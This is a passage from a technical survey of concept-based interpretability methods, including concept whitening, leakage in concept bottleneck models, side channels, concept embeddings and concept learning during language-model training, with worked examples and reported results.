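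A round cloud stays round when it turns, so developers can choose any rotation Q without undoing the whitening. They choose the one that puts the examples of each concept as far as possible along that concept's axis. If mⱼ is the average activation for examples of concept j, and qⱼ is column j of Q, they maximise

q₁ᵀW(m₁ − μ) + … + qₖᵀW(mₖ − μ), with QᵀQ = I

The condition QᵀQ = I keeps the axes at right angles. The layer's output is QᵀW(z − μ).

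For example, a layer with two activations might have the covariance matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The activations then have a variance of 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and only 0.2 along the other diagonal, (1, −1). The formula gives W ≈ [[1.49, −0.75], [−0.75, 1.49]]. After centring, the airplane examples might average (1, 0.8) and the bed examples (0, 0.6).

| Step | Airplane average | Bed average | Angle between them |
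|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | (1, 0.8) | (0, 0.6) | 51° |
| Whitened | (0.89, 0.45) | (−0.45, 0.89) | 90° |
| Rotated | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |

Whitening does not always put two concepts' average activations at right angles. When it doesn't, the axes, which are perpendicular, cannot line up with both averages, so a rotation that brings one axis closer to its average can move the other further away.

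The network learns the task with the rotation fixed, and after every 20 batches the procedure uses the concept examples to update the rotation with everything else fixed. The concept examples therefore directly affect only how the axes turn, whereas the concept loss in a bottleneck directly changes the features that the earlier layers compute.

In an image network, each axis produces a map with one number per region of the image. To get a single concept score, Chen and colleagues took the highest value in each small block of the map and averaged those values. The later layers still receive the whole map.

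### Accuracy and purity

Most image networks already contain layers that centre and rescale activations. Chen and colleagues replaced one of these layers with a whitening layer in each of four trained networks, then trained each network for one more pass through Places365, a dataset of scene images. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original.

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
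|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

This makes whitening easy to adopt, but it is weak evidence that the networks rely on the concepts. Whitening and rotation are reversible, so the layer can pass on all the information it did before, mostly along unlabelled axes.

The researchers tested whether a network used a concept by shuffling the values on that concept's axis between images and measuring how much the loss rose. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the network worse at recognizing airfields but not bedrooms. They also tried the method on 9,058 images of skin lesions, using "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm wide" as concepts. The age axis made almost no difference to the diagnosis. The size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the layer's axes, but the most important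 axis was an unlabelled one that seemed to respond to the lesion's border. Doctors also use the border, so this axis could suggest a useful new concept. A person who read only the two named axes would have missed the axis that mattered most to the diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues measured purity as the AUC for ranking crops of one kind of object above crops of 79 other kinds. Purity was much higher in the sixteenth layer of ResNet18 than in the second. The AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.99 for airplanes, from 0.69 to 0.91 for beds and from 0.76 to 0.97 for people. The images that scored highest on the early "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background, so the axis represented something simpler than airplanes.

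For most of the 14 concepts and eight layers tested, the whitened axes had a higher AUC than either linear probes on an ordinary network or that network's best single filter. But the comparison put the probes at a disadvantage. The researchers trained each probe to distinguish crops of one object from whole scenes, then tested it on crops of other objects. A probe could do well in training by detecting that an image was a crop, which didn't help in the test.

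The mathematics also gives little reason to expect whitening alone to beat a good probe. With a single concept, the best rotation gives a score proportional to

(m − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)

If the concept examples come from the same images as the covariance matrix, a linear probe fitted by least squares ranks those images in the same order as the concept's axis does. Any advantage of concept whitening over probes must then come from the further training or from how the researchers fitted the probes.

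### Labels alone barely separated the concepts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether concept labels would separate the concepts without whitening. They trained a standard ResNet18 with an auxiliary loss for classifying seven concepts along seven of the layer's axes. Like the multitask network that Koh and colleagues tested, this network learned from concept labels but had no bottleneck.

They measured separation by cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction and 0 for activations at right angles. The ratio in the table is the average similarity between examples of different concepts divided by the average similarity between examples of the same concept. A ratio of 1 would mean that a bed resembles an airplane as much as it resembles another bed.

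| Network | Similarity between concepts | Ratio to similarity within concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Standard with auxiliary concept loss | about 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The labels lowered the ratio only from 0.94 to 0.85. Concepts can be easy to classify and still point in nearly the same direction. If one concept's examples all lie at (10, 1) and another's at (10, −1), the sign of the second number always tells them apart, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. A classification loss trains the network to put examples on the correct sides of a boundary, but it has no term for the angle between the concepts.

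Chen and colleagues conclude that whitening is crucial for representing pure concepts. Their figures support a narrower claim, because they compare activations across the whole layer, and the auxiliary loss acted directly on only seven of its 512 axes. The ratio could stay high even if each of those seven units responded only to its own concept. The table also implies that similarity between images of the same concept, such as two photographs of beds, fell from about 0.79 in the standard network to about 0.14 in the whitened one. Whitening made the activations for nearly all images less alike, whether or not the images showed the same concept.

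### Predicting every concept from every axis

Mahinpei and colleagues, whose digit experiments had revealed leakage in concept bottlenecks, also tested concept whitening. They trained a small network to tell whether handwritten digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. They aligned one of the eight axes in its last convolutional layer with "is 1" and another with "is 2". They left the other six free and did not label "is 3".

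In most runs, only one of the two aligned axes reached a high AUC. The researchers chose a run in which both exceeded 0.9. This run also passed Chen and colleagues' other checks, with less correlation between axes and less similarity between concepts. They then trained a separate small network to identify the digits from the map of a single axis. It could predict any of the three concepts from any of the eight axes with over 95 percent accuracy. If the six digits are equally common, always answering "no" would be right 83 percent of the time, so the small network made at least 70 percent fewer errors than that.

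One reason is that the purity score uses a single number per axis, while the map contains many. Suppose a map has four regions. One image produces a 1 in the top left and another produces a 1 in the bottom right, with zeros elsewhere. The two maps have the same average and the same maximum, but the position of the 1 distinguishes them. A map of where a digit's strokes lie is a rough picture of the digit, so a second network can recognise the digit from the map.

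That explains how the information survived, but not whether the original network used it. In this network, pooling reduced each map to one number before the last step, so the answer could not depend on the full maps. The surviving information would be a more serious problem in a deeper network, where more convolutional layers follow the whitening.

The weights in the last step were still misleading about how important each concept was. Recognising a 1 and recognising a 2 are equally important to the task, but the "is 1" axis had a weight of 0.874 and the "is 2" axis 0.056. The network could probably recognise 2s from its unlabelled axes.

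The other reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Let x be −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and let y = x². The average of x is 0 and so is the average of xy, which equals x³. The covariance is therefore

E[xy] − E[x]·E[y] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0

Yet x determines y completely, and the two share 0.92 bits of mutual information. Whitening would only shift and rescale this pair, and no rotation would make the two axes independent. A linear probe that predicts y from x is right in at most two thirds of cases, while a nonlinear one is right in all of them. Whitening removes only linear relationships, so a layer can pass linear tests and still mix its concepts.

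Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found signs that the summary number itself is impure. On their oracle impurity score, which uses nonlinear classifiers, whitened axes did as badly as methods trained without concept labels, or worse, even when the researchers reduced each map to one number. Full maps scored worse still, while concept bottlenecks had the lowest impurity. They conclude that supervision alone may not be enough for pure concepts. Part of the whitened networks' bad score may reflect missing rather than extra information, since the score counts both and Mahinpei and colleagues found that aligned axes often failed to learn their own concepts.

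*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compared removing correlation with reducing mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. Its bird-recognition models had a group of labelled concept units and a group of unlabelled ones. One version whitened all the units together, without rotating them, and another penalized the estimated mutual information between the two groups during training. The researchers then replaced each photograph's concept values with those of another photograph chosen at random. If the unlabelled units had contained no information about the concepts, accuracy should have fallen almost to chance.

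| Model | Accuracy with true concepts | Accuracy with random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No unlabelled units | 99% | 2% |
| Unlabelled units, untreated | 93% | 75% |
| Unlabelled units, whitened | 96% | 60% |
| Unlabelled units, mutual information penalty | 96% | 19% |

Whitening and the penalty gave similar results when the concepts were corrected, but not when they were randomized. With random concepts, the whitened model could still identify most birds from its unlabelled units, which were supposed to hold information other than the concepts. Nonlinear dependence may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers' procedure can stop before whitening is complete and leave some linear correlation. On knee x-rays, the two methods had almost the same accuracy with random concepts, 38 and 40 percent, close to the 39 percent of a model with no unlabelled units.

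### Concepts that naturally occur together

Complete decorrelation is also the wrong goal when the concepts themselves are correlated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, giving "airplane" and "sky" as an example.

Suppose the "airplane" and "sky" labels have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, so the labels are 60° apart, but whitened axes have to be 90° apart. The best compromise that treats both labels equally turns each axis 15° away from its label. If the layer represents both concepts perfectly, the "airplane" axis equals about 1.1 times the airplane label minus 0.3 times the sky label, with both labels in standard units, so an airplane in the sky would score lower on that axis than one in a hangar.

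Chen and colleagues suggest grouping related concepts by topic and requiring only that different topics be uncorrelated. In the covariance matrix, "airplane" and "sky" would share a block and could be correlated, while entries outside the blocks would be zero.

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) warn of the opposite error, in which the airplane axis also captures sky. Concept whitening fits each axis to the average of a concept's examples, and that average includes whatever usually appears with the concept. Suppose an airplane adds (1, 0) to the activations and sky adds (0, 1), and sky appears in 90 percent of photographs with airplanes and 30 percent of those without. The average activations of the two groups then differ by (1, 0.6), which is tilted 31° from the airplane direction towards sky.

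Whitening can correct this lean if the layer also represents sky clearly, but one of Chen and colleagues' examples suggests that it does not always. A photograph of a sunset ranked low on the "airplane" axis in an early layer and higher in later ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may have been using skies to detect airplanes.

Zhou and Gerych estimate all concept directions together, by regression on 256 labels for every image. In the example above, the regression attributes the 0.6 to the sky label and recovers (1, 0) for the airplane. They then train small networks on top of a fixed vision-language model to make these directions closer to perpendicular. To test this, they add up an image's scores for ten of its concepts and check whether the image ranks among the top five of 278 by this total.

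| Treatment of the directions | Right image in the top five |
|---|---|
| Regression only | 57.5% |
| Regression, then made perpendicular after training | 65.7% |
| Regression, with training towards right angles | 72.8% |

Making the directions exactly perpendicular afterwards gave only about half the improvement, because the image representations had not changed. The separation also made single concepts harder to predict, with an average AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.907 for directions based on simple group averages. Sky is evidence of an airplane, so a direction that ignores it predicts airplanes less well. Developers may therefore have to choose between a unit that predicts its concept as accurately as possible and one that represents little besides that concept.

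### Whitening outside image recognition

Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of network. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, used it in a model that predicts where people intend to go during a simulated rescue in Minecraft. They used possible reasons for a person's choice as the concepts, and they report that whitening can improve predictions under the right conditions. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) describes a whitening layer in networks that classify materials.

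Other projects use only the whitening step. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whitened the concept units and unlabelled units in the networks of robots that played tag in teams. They often had to stop the whitening early because more complete whitening made training unstable. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) whitens activations before fitting a probe, which removes correlations that rescaling each activation separately would leave. After whitening, a probe with small weights also has scores that vary little, so keeping the weights small discourages the probe from separating some examples by a much wider margin than it needs.

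Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, applied whitening and rotation to language models. They collected harmful and harmless answers to harmful requests, found the main directions in each set, and aligned these with separate axes in the last layer. While the model generates text, their method sets the harmful axes to zero and then reverses the rotation and whitening, so the model needs no retraining. Another language model judged the outputs. The method produced more harmless answers than the unaltered model in all 12 comparisons on Llama models and in six of eight on Phi-3, but in only five of 12 on Gemma.

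The labels distinguished only harmful answers from harmless ones, so Belo and colleagues named each axis by reading the ten answers most aligned with it. One axis represented identity theft at its positive end and bomb making at its negative end. Setting that axis to zero removes both concepts, but a person who reads it as a single concept would misunderstand half of its range. Chen and colleagues' image method has a similar gap, because its rotation moves a concept's examples towards the positive end of an axis but doesn't constrain what lies at the negative end.

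## Designs that limit the extra information or give it a separate place

Concept whitening leaves most of a layer's axes unlabelled, so the network can use them for information that the concepts do not cover. A strict bottleneck has only concept units, so if its concepts leave out information the task needs, the final answers get worse when each unit encodes only its own concept. A model that still gives good answers must be carrying the missing information in its concept units.

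Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because labeling every example is expensive and developers rarely know in advance which concepts a task will need. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* notes that concept lists generated by a language model can also lack information the task requires, and that some designs then add uninterpretable parts to the bottleneck to recover accuracy.

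Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the shortfall with a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The completeness score divides the information that the true concepts c carry about the task label y by the information that c and the input x together carry about y. In Mahinpei and colleagues' test with three numbers, the two labelled concepts carry half a bit of information about a task label with one bit of uncertainty. The inputs supply nearly all the rest, so the score is about 0.5.

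### Passing on only yes or no

The most direct remedy is a hard bottleneck with independent training, which passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor. Makonnen and colleagues write that this reduces accuracy because the concept predictor and the label predictor never train together and so can't adapt to each other.

Havasi and colleagues' hard models set each concept to 0 or 1 at random according to its predicted probability, rather than rounding that probability. They compute an answer from these values, repeat the process 200 times, and average the answers. If the predicted probability of "black wing" is 0.7, the concept is set to 1 in about 140 of the 200 draws.

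This method makes extra information much harder to exploit but does not block it completely, because the probability still affects the average. In the coin-flip example, a label predictor that had learned the pattern could use the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 to work out the second coin. A label predictor trained on the true concepts has learned that the first coin does not help, so it gives the same answer for a 0 as for a 1, and the average is the same whatever the probability.

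Drawing the concepts separately causes a different problem. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Separate draws will give the animal both fur and scales a quarter of the time, and neither a quarter of the time. The label predictor has never seen such an animal in training. Havasi and colleagues therefore built an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts the concepts one after another and takes the earlier results into account:

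p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

If the model has drawn "fur", it can now give "scales" a probability close to zero.

Corrections also spread from one concept to the others. Suppose the model predicts fur first, with a probability of 0.5, and then gives scales a probability of 0.02 after "fur" and 0.9 after "no fur". If an expert confirms that the animal has scales, the model still draws "fur" half the time, but it weights each draw by the probability of scales after that draw. The weighted probability of fur falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.9), or about 2 percent.

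Havasi and colleagues tested the design on the bird collection and on hospital records. For the hospital records, they defined 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", from patients' vital signs. The task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 that alerts staff to patients who are getting worse. Both concept sets were complete. The table shows how often each model got every concept right at once, which is much harder than getting a high average accuracy across concepts.

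| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: task accuracy | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

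Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' lower concept accuracy to leakage. That explanation is plausible for the joint model with λ = 0.01, which classified 82 percent of the birds correctly but almost never predicted all of a bird's attributes correctly. Leakage cannot explain the gap between the independent soft model and the plain hard model, because the task label doesn't influence either model's concept predictor. A more likely reason is that the hard bird model was trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60. On the hospital data, where both were trained for 20 passes, their concept scores were identical.

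The autoregressive model's 81.4 percent on birds is also less impressive than it looks, because with species-level labels, getting all 112 concepts right is nearly the same as recognising the species. Once the first few concepts have narrowed down the species, the model can fill in the others without using the rest of the photograph. On the hospital data, where the concepts describe each patient separately, the gain was only 2.3 percentage points.

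Predicting concepts in sequence is slow. One training pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds, compared with 27 for the plain hard model. Makonnen and colleagues describe a faster successor, the stochastic concept bottleneck model, which learns one joint distribution over all the concept scores.

Modelling how concepts depend on each other could let extra information through in a new way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this by shuffling the concept labels before training. The accuracy of its own design, which also models the dependencies, stayed at or near chance. The stochastic model reached 5 percent accuracy on a task with 100 categories, where chance is 1 percent. When both designs were trained on correctly matched labels, replacing all the concepts with their true values raised their accuracy. These results suggest that modelling the dependencies adds little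 leakage. But shuffled labels have no connection with the images, so the test cannot detect a model that uses combinations of real labels as a code. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that hard concepts irrelevant to the task can still carry unintended information, as the random ink concepts did for handwritten digits.

### Penalising everything beyond the label

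A hard bottleneck limits what reaches the label predictor and leaves the underlying concept scores as they were. Almudévar and colleagues try to clean the units themselves. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a third term to the usual two, and training maximises

log q(y | z) + β·Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ·Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

averaged over the training examples. The first term rewards correct final answers, and the second rewards each unit zⱼ for predicting its concept cⱼ. In the third, KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the unit's distribution given the whole input with the distribution expected from the concept label alone. When the two match, the unit meets the condition for minimality.

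For a yes-or-no concept, the unit's output is a number f(x) plus random noise with a variance of 1. The target is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", so the penalty for a "yes" is (f(x) − 3)²/2. If the "black wing" unit averages 2.6 for crows and 3.4 for ravens, each species adds a penalty of 0.08, multiplied by γ, and training pushes both averages towards 3.

The noise hides part of the difference that remains. With one noisy reading, the best cut-off tells crows from ravens correctly only 66 percent of the time. An ordinary concept unit has no noise, so a label predictor can in principle distinguish values that are almost equal. The fixed targets also make corrections simple, because an expert enters 3 or −3, whereas Koh and colleagues had to take typical scores from the training data.

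Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the units revealed about attributes left out of the concept set, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The omitted attributes were the floor and wall colours in the computer-drawn scenes, and those in 15 unlabelled groups for birds. The table gives the average reduction in uncertainty as "extra information".

| Model | Scenes: extra information | Scenes: task accuracy | Birds: extra information | Birds: task accuracy |
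|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal, small γ | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, large γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The hard model's scores contained as much extra information as the standard bottleneck's. The hard model's label predictor could not use that information, but a person who reads the scores or fits a probe to them gets no cleaner a signal than from the standard bottleneck.

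With a large γ, the minimal model removed the floor and wall colours completely. On bird images, it removed about a third of the extra information and lost 4 points of task accuracy, while average concept accuracy fell only from 96.3 percent in the standard bottleneck to 95.8. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult for varied images. They do not consider the lower task accuracy a defect, because it means the answers depend less on information outside the concepts.

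The results for a small γ show that a leakage measure can miss the most important leak. The units had lost nearly all information about the floor and wall colours, but the model still identified every shape. The concepts alone support only about 30 percent accuracy, so the units must have encoded the shape itself. The first term of the objective rewards that information, so it is likely to be the last to disappear. A developer who lowers γ until accuracy recovers may be letting the units encode the shape again.

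Corrections would not necessarily reveal this. Among the minimal models in Almudévar and colleagues' tests, those with a small or medium γ responded best to corrections, especially when the expert corrected only some of the concepts.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses a cruder restriction, limiting how many concepts can contribute to each prediction. This prevents a model from combining small leaks from hundreds of units, but a single soft unit can still leak extra information.

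### A side channel for what the labels leave out

Almudévar and colleagues also suggest adding an unlabelled variable for whatever the task needs and the concepts lack, so that the concept units can encode only their concepts. Hybrid models already do a simple version of this by placing unlabelled units beside the concept units and giving both to the label predictor. But adding an unlabelled unit does not ensure this separation. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the extra unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the labelled units kept leaking information.

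Havasi and colleagues built a stricter version. Their side channel consists of unlabelled yes-or-no variables z, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for birds. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)]

where E is the average over values of z drawn from the model's predictions. The label predictor receives the true concepts during training, so the model has no reason to hide information about the task in its concept predictions. It can put that information in z.

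The side channel can also be switched off. A small extra network is trained to predict z from the concepts alone, and its prediction replaces the real z. Information about the particular photograph can then reach the answer only through the concepts. The same model can therefore answer with or without the side channel.

Havasi and colleagues trained this model on part of each concept set. It was about as accurate as a soft joint model with the side channel on, and performed like a hard model that had never had a side channel when it was off. The difference between the two settings also estimates the completeness score. This estimate includes only what the side channel captures, so a side channel that is too small would make the concepts look more complete than they are. To avoid this, the researchers chose sizes beyond which extra variables brought no significant improvement.

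On birds, the estimated score reached 1 before the accuracy obtainable from the true concepts peaked. Havasi and colleagues explain that a supplied label can help to identify the species even when it describes something the photograph does not show, such as the colour of a hidden belly.

Researchers disagree about what a model loses when it has a side channel. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that it loses both interpretability and the ability to be corrected, but Havasi and colleagues' tests contradict the claim about correction. On the hospital data, corrections worked as well with a side channel as in a model trained on all the concepts, and on the bird data they caught up after the first one or two groups of concepts were corrected.

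The criticism about interpretability is harder to dismiss, because the training objective does not stop z from duplicating the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues tested bird models with continuous unlabelled units. When they replaced the concept values with random ones, the untreated model still identified 75 percent of the species. Correcting the concepts to their true values would not reveal such a duplicate, because the concepts and the duplicate would then point to the same answer.

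### Two vectors for every concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, argue that hybrid models respond badly to corrections because the information in their unlabelled units is not tied to any concept. Their alternative gives each concept more room. The network computes two vectors for a concept from the input, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. It also computes a probability p̂ that the concept is present, and mixes the vectors accordingly:

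ĉ = p̂·c⁺ + (1 − p̂)·c⁻

For a certain crow, the "black wing" vectors might be c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (0, −1). If the network wrongly gives black wings a probability of 0.1, the label predictor receives (0.2, −0.8). If an expert sees that the wing is black and sets p̂ to 1, the label predictor receives (2, 1) instead.

Training makes the same kind of correction at random, replacing each p̂ with the true label some of the time (a quarter of the time in Espinosa Zarlenga's later experiments). The label predictor learns to use the vectors an expert would select. When a correction occurs, task feedback changes only the vector for the concept's true state. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that these models match or exceed the task accuracy of ordinary networks and gain more from corrections than standard bottlenecks do.

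*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) points out two weaknesses in training with the random corrections. The penalty for a wrong answer is the same however many concepts the model has just received, and every concept is equally likely to be corrected. The paper's own design learns which concepts to ask about and penalises answers more heavily if they are still wrong after many corrections.

All of this helps the model use corrections, but both vectors depend on the photograph and can carry a great deal besides the concept. Suppose c⁺ is (2, 1) for crows and (2, 3) for ravens, and p̂ is 0.97 for both. A person who reads p̂ sees the same evidence of a black wing for both species, while the label predictor receives vectors that separate them. Setting p̂ to 1 does not remove this difference, and corrections work well partly because they leave such extra information in place.

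Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected the vectors to preserve more information about the input than single numbers could, and so improve accuracy. Their measure of concept quality does not penalize this extra information. It groups inputs with similar vectors and checks whether the members of each group share the same concept label. For the concept "black wings", the score is perfect even if crows form one group and ravens another, because every bird in both groups has black wings.

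Parisini and colleagues treated the extra information as leakage. They found that the vectors carried information about other concepts as well as the task information that the design deliberately lets through. Almudévar and colleagues' measurements mostly agree. On photographs in ten categories, concept embeddings reduced uncertainty about unlabelled attributes by 27.2 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for a standard bottleneck and 19.8 percent for an ordinary network. In the computer-drawn scenes, the embeddings revealed about twice as much as the standard bottleneck about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task (40.9 against 20.6 percent), but slightly less about the floor and wall colours.

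### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper accepts that such models leak and asks whether this does any harm. It splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that an expert overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ. In a hybrid model, the labelled units form the first part and the unlabelled units the second. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
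- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where Y is the task label, X the input, C the true concepts, R all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except the i-th. Under the first condition, the remainder supplies everything about the task that the input contains and the concepts lack. Under the second, the part that experts overwrite is as informative about the task as the true concept would be, even to someone who can see the remainder.

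To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for wrong answers given after an expert has corrected every concept:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer with all the concepts set to their true values. If the label predictor makes the best possible use of its input and corrections leave the remainder alone, the lowest value this loss can reach is

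H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data determine H(Y | C), so the loss can fall further only if I(Y; R | C) increases. This is the information about Y that R adds to C, and sufficiency requires it. Independent training is the limit as the weight on L_int goes to infinity.

The second condition has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga instead offers a hypothesis based on the idea that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. When training repeatedly supplies the true concept in a fixed place, using it there should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

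In the test with 22 bird concepts, the hybrid model trained with this loss identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for the clean bottleneck. Without the loss, the hybrid model did not improve when experts corrected its concepts. On average, 2.0 of its five largest weights for a species matched the clean bottleneck's without the loss, compared with 4.3 with it.

The remedy also worked on several other leaky designs, and it made even an ordinary network trained with no concept loss respond to corrections. When Espinosa Zarlenga used all 112 concepts, the leaky models responded to corrections without the added loss, although some improved much less than the clean bottleneck. This suggests that missing concepts are a large part of why leaky models don't respond to corrections.

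Two further tests show the remedy's limits. The first gave models nine of the 85 labelled attributes in a set of animal photographs. Joint bottlenecks trained with the added loss started more accurate than the clean bottleneck, but became less accurate as experts corrected them. They have no separate remainder, so each correction erased some of the information they relied on.

The second test used a collection with 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly disabled 75 percent of the unlabelled units during training, to stop the models from memorising the images and make them rely on the concepts. The loss alone does not ensure that they do. If the unlabelled units contain the whole answer, a label predictor can ignore the concepts and still have a loss of zero. Sufficiency then holds perfectly, but localisation fails. Whether training avoids that solution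 depends on the data and the network.

### Responding to corrections and accounting for the answer

The experiments show that a leaky model can respond properly to corrections, but this does not mean that its concept readings account for its answers. Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of black or pale wings and crested or smooth heads, and a model has a labelled unit for the wing and an unlabelled unit for the crest. The model always names the right species, and correcting the wing unit always has the right effect, so both conditions for benign leakage hold exactly. Yet the wing unit carries only one of the two bits that determine the answer, so a person who reads it cannot tell why the model chose a crested species over a smooth-headed one.

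The bird test suggests how large this gap is in a trained model. The hybrid model was right about 26 percentage points more often than the clean bottleneck, and these extra answers made up roughly a third of the hybrid's correct answers. The concept readings were about equally good in both models, so most of the extra answers probably depended on the unlabelled units.

The ordinary network trained without a concept loss has the reverse mismatch, which shows that units useful for correcting a concept are not necessarily good for reading it. The network responded well to corrections, but before any correction, the units that experts overwrote ranked a bird without the attribute above a bird with it in about one in five pairs.

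Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a clean bottleneck with the same incomplete concepts explains no more and is far less accurate. This is persuasive for someone who mainly wants the right answer and some of the reasons for it, but it overlooks the difference between explaining the world and explaining the model. Incomplete concepts cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but in a hard bottleneck they fully determine the model's answer, including its mistakes. They do not explain how the model arrived at the concept values, and the "black wing" unit may still be responding to the head.

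A radiologist correcting a diagnostic tool and a birdwatcher entering a bird's belly colour into a field guide both need the tool to use their input properly. Benign leakage is acceptable in both cases, and the extra accuracy is valuable. Developers should still test what happens when people correct only a few concepts, because Verghese and colleagues proved that such corrections can increase the error even when the extra information is kept separate.

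Other uses depend on reading the concept units rather than correcting them. An auditor may want to know whether a lender's model based a refusal on the applicant's sex. A medical researcher may want to learn which symptoms predict a disease. A safety monitor may read a "deceptive" unit in a language model without overwriting it. It is little help to these people that a model responds well to corrections, because the information that determines its output may lie outside the units they read.

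Havasi and colleagues' removable side channel partly avoids the choice, since a developer can compute each answer with the side channel on and then off. If the two answers differ, information outside the concepts changed the result. If they agree, the concepts alone would have been enough to produce the answer, although the side channel may also have contributed.

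## Concept supervision in language models

A bird classifier can work from about a hundred attributes, but a language model has to predict text on any subject. No list of labelled concepts covers everything this requires, so developers add unlabelled units, as they do in hybrid image models. Developers also have to improve on a stronger baseline, because ordinary language models learn many concepts without concept labels.

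### What next-word prediction already teaches

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked how two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B (about 410 million and one billion weights), learned concepts during training. Both models learned only by predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. The researchers fitted linear probes for 12 concepts to 19 saved versions of each model, from step 1 to step 143,000 of training. Five of the concepts were measures of how common a word or phrase is, four were grammatical properties such as part of speech, and three were properties of meaning, such as whether a name belongs to a person or a place.

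The researchers corrected for memorised words by subtracting the score of a control probe trained with a random label for each word. The corrected scores usually rose throughout training.

They also measured how strongly the prediction loss was acting on each concept's directions at a given moment. For each token, the gradient g records how small changes in a layer's activations would change the loss. If U stands for the k directions that a concept's probe uses, in a layer with d activations, the share of the gradient along those directions is

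share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

In a layer with d activations, k random directions would capture k/d of the gradient on average. The researchers therefore calculated log₂(share ÷ (k/d)) for the real concept and subtracted the same quantity for the random labels. They call the result Concept Energy. For example, if a concept has 10 directions in a layer with 1,000 activations, the share expected by chance is 1 percent. If the concept's directions capture 4 percent of the gradient and those for the random labels capture 2 percent, its Concept Energy is log₂(4) − log₂(2) = 1.

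From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 90 percent of measurements on the larger model and 87 percent on the smaller one. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for nine of the 12 concepts in the larger model and 11 in the smaller. But when the researchers dated Concept Energy by the point at which half of a concept's total had built up, it came first for only four concepts in each model. They warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept.

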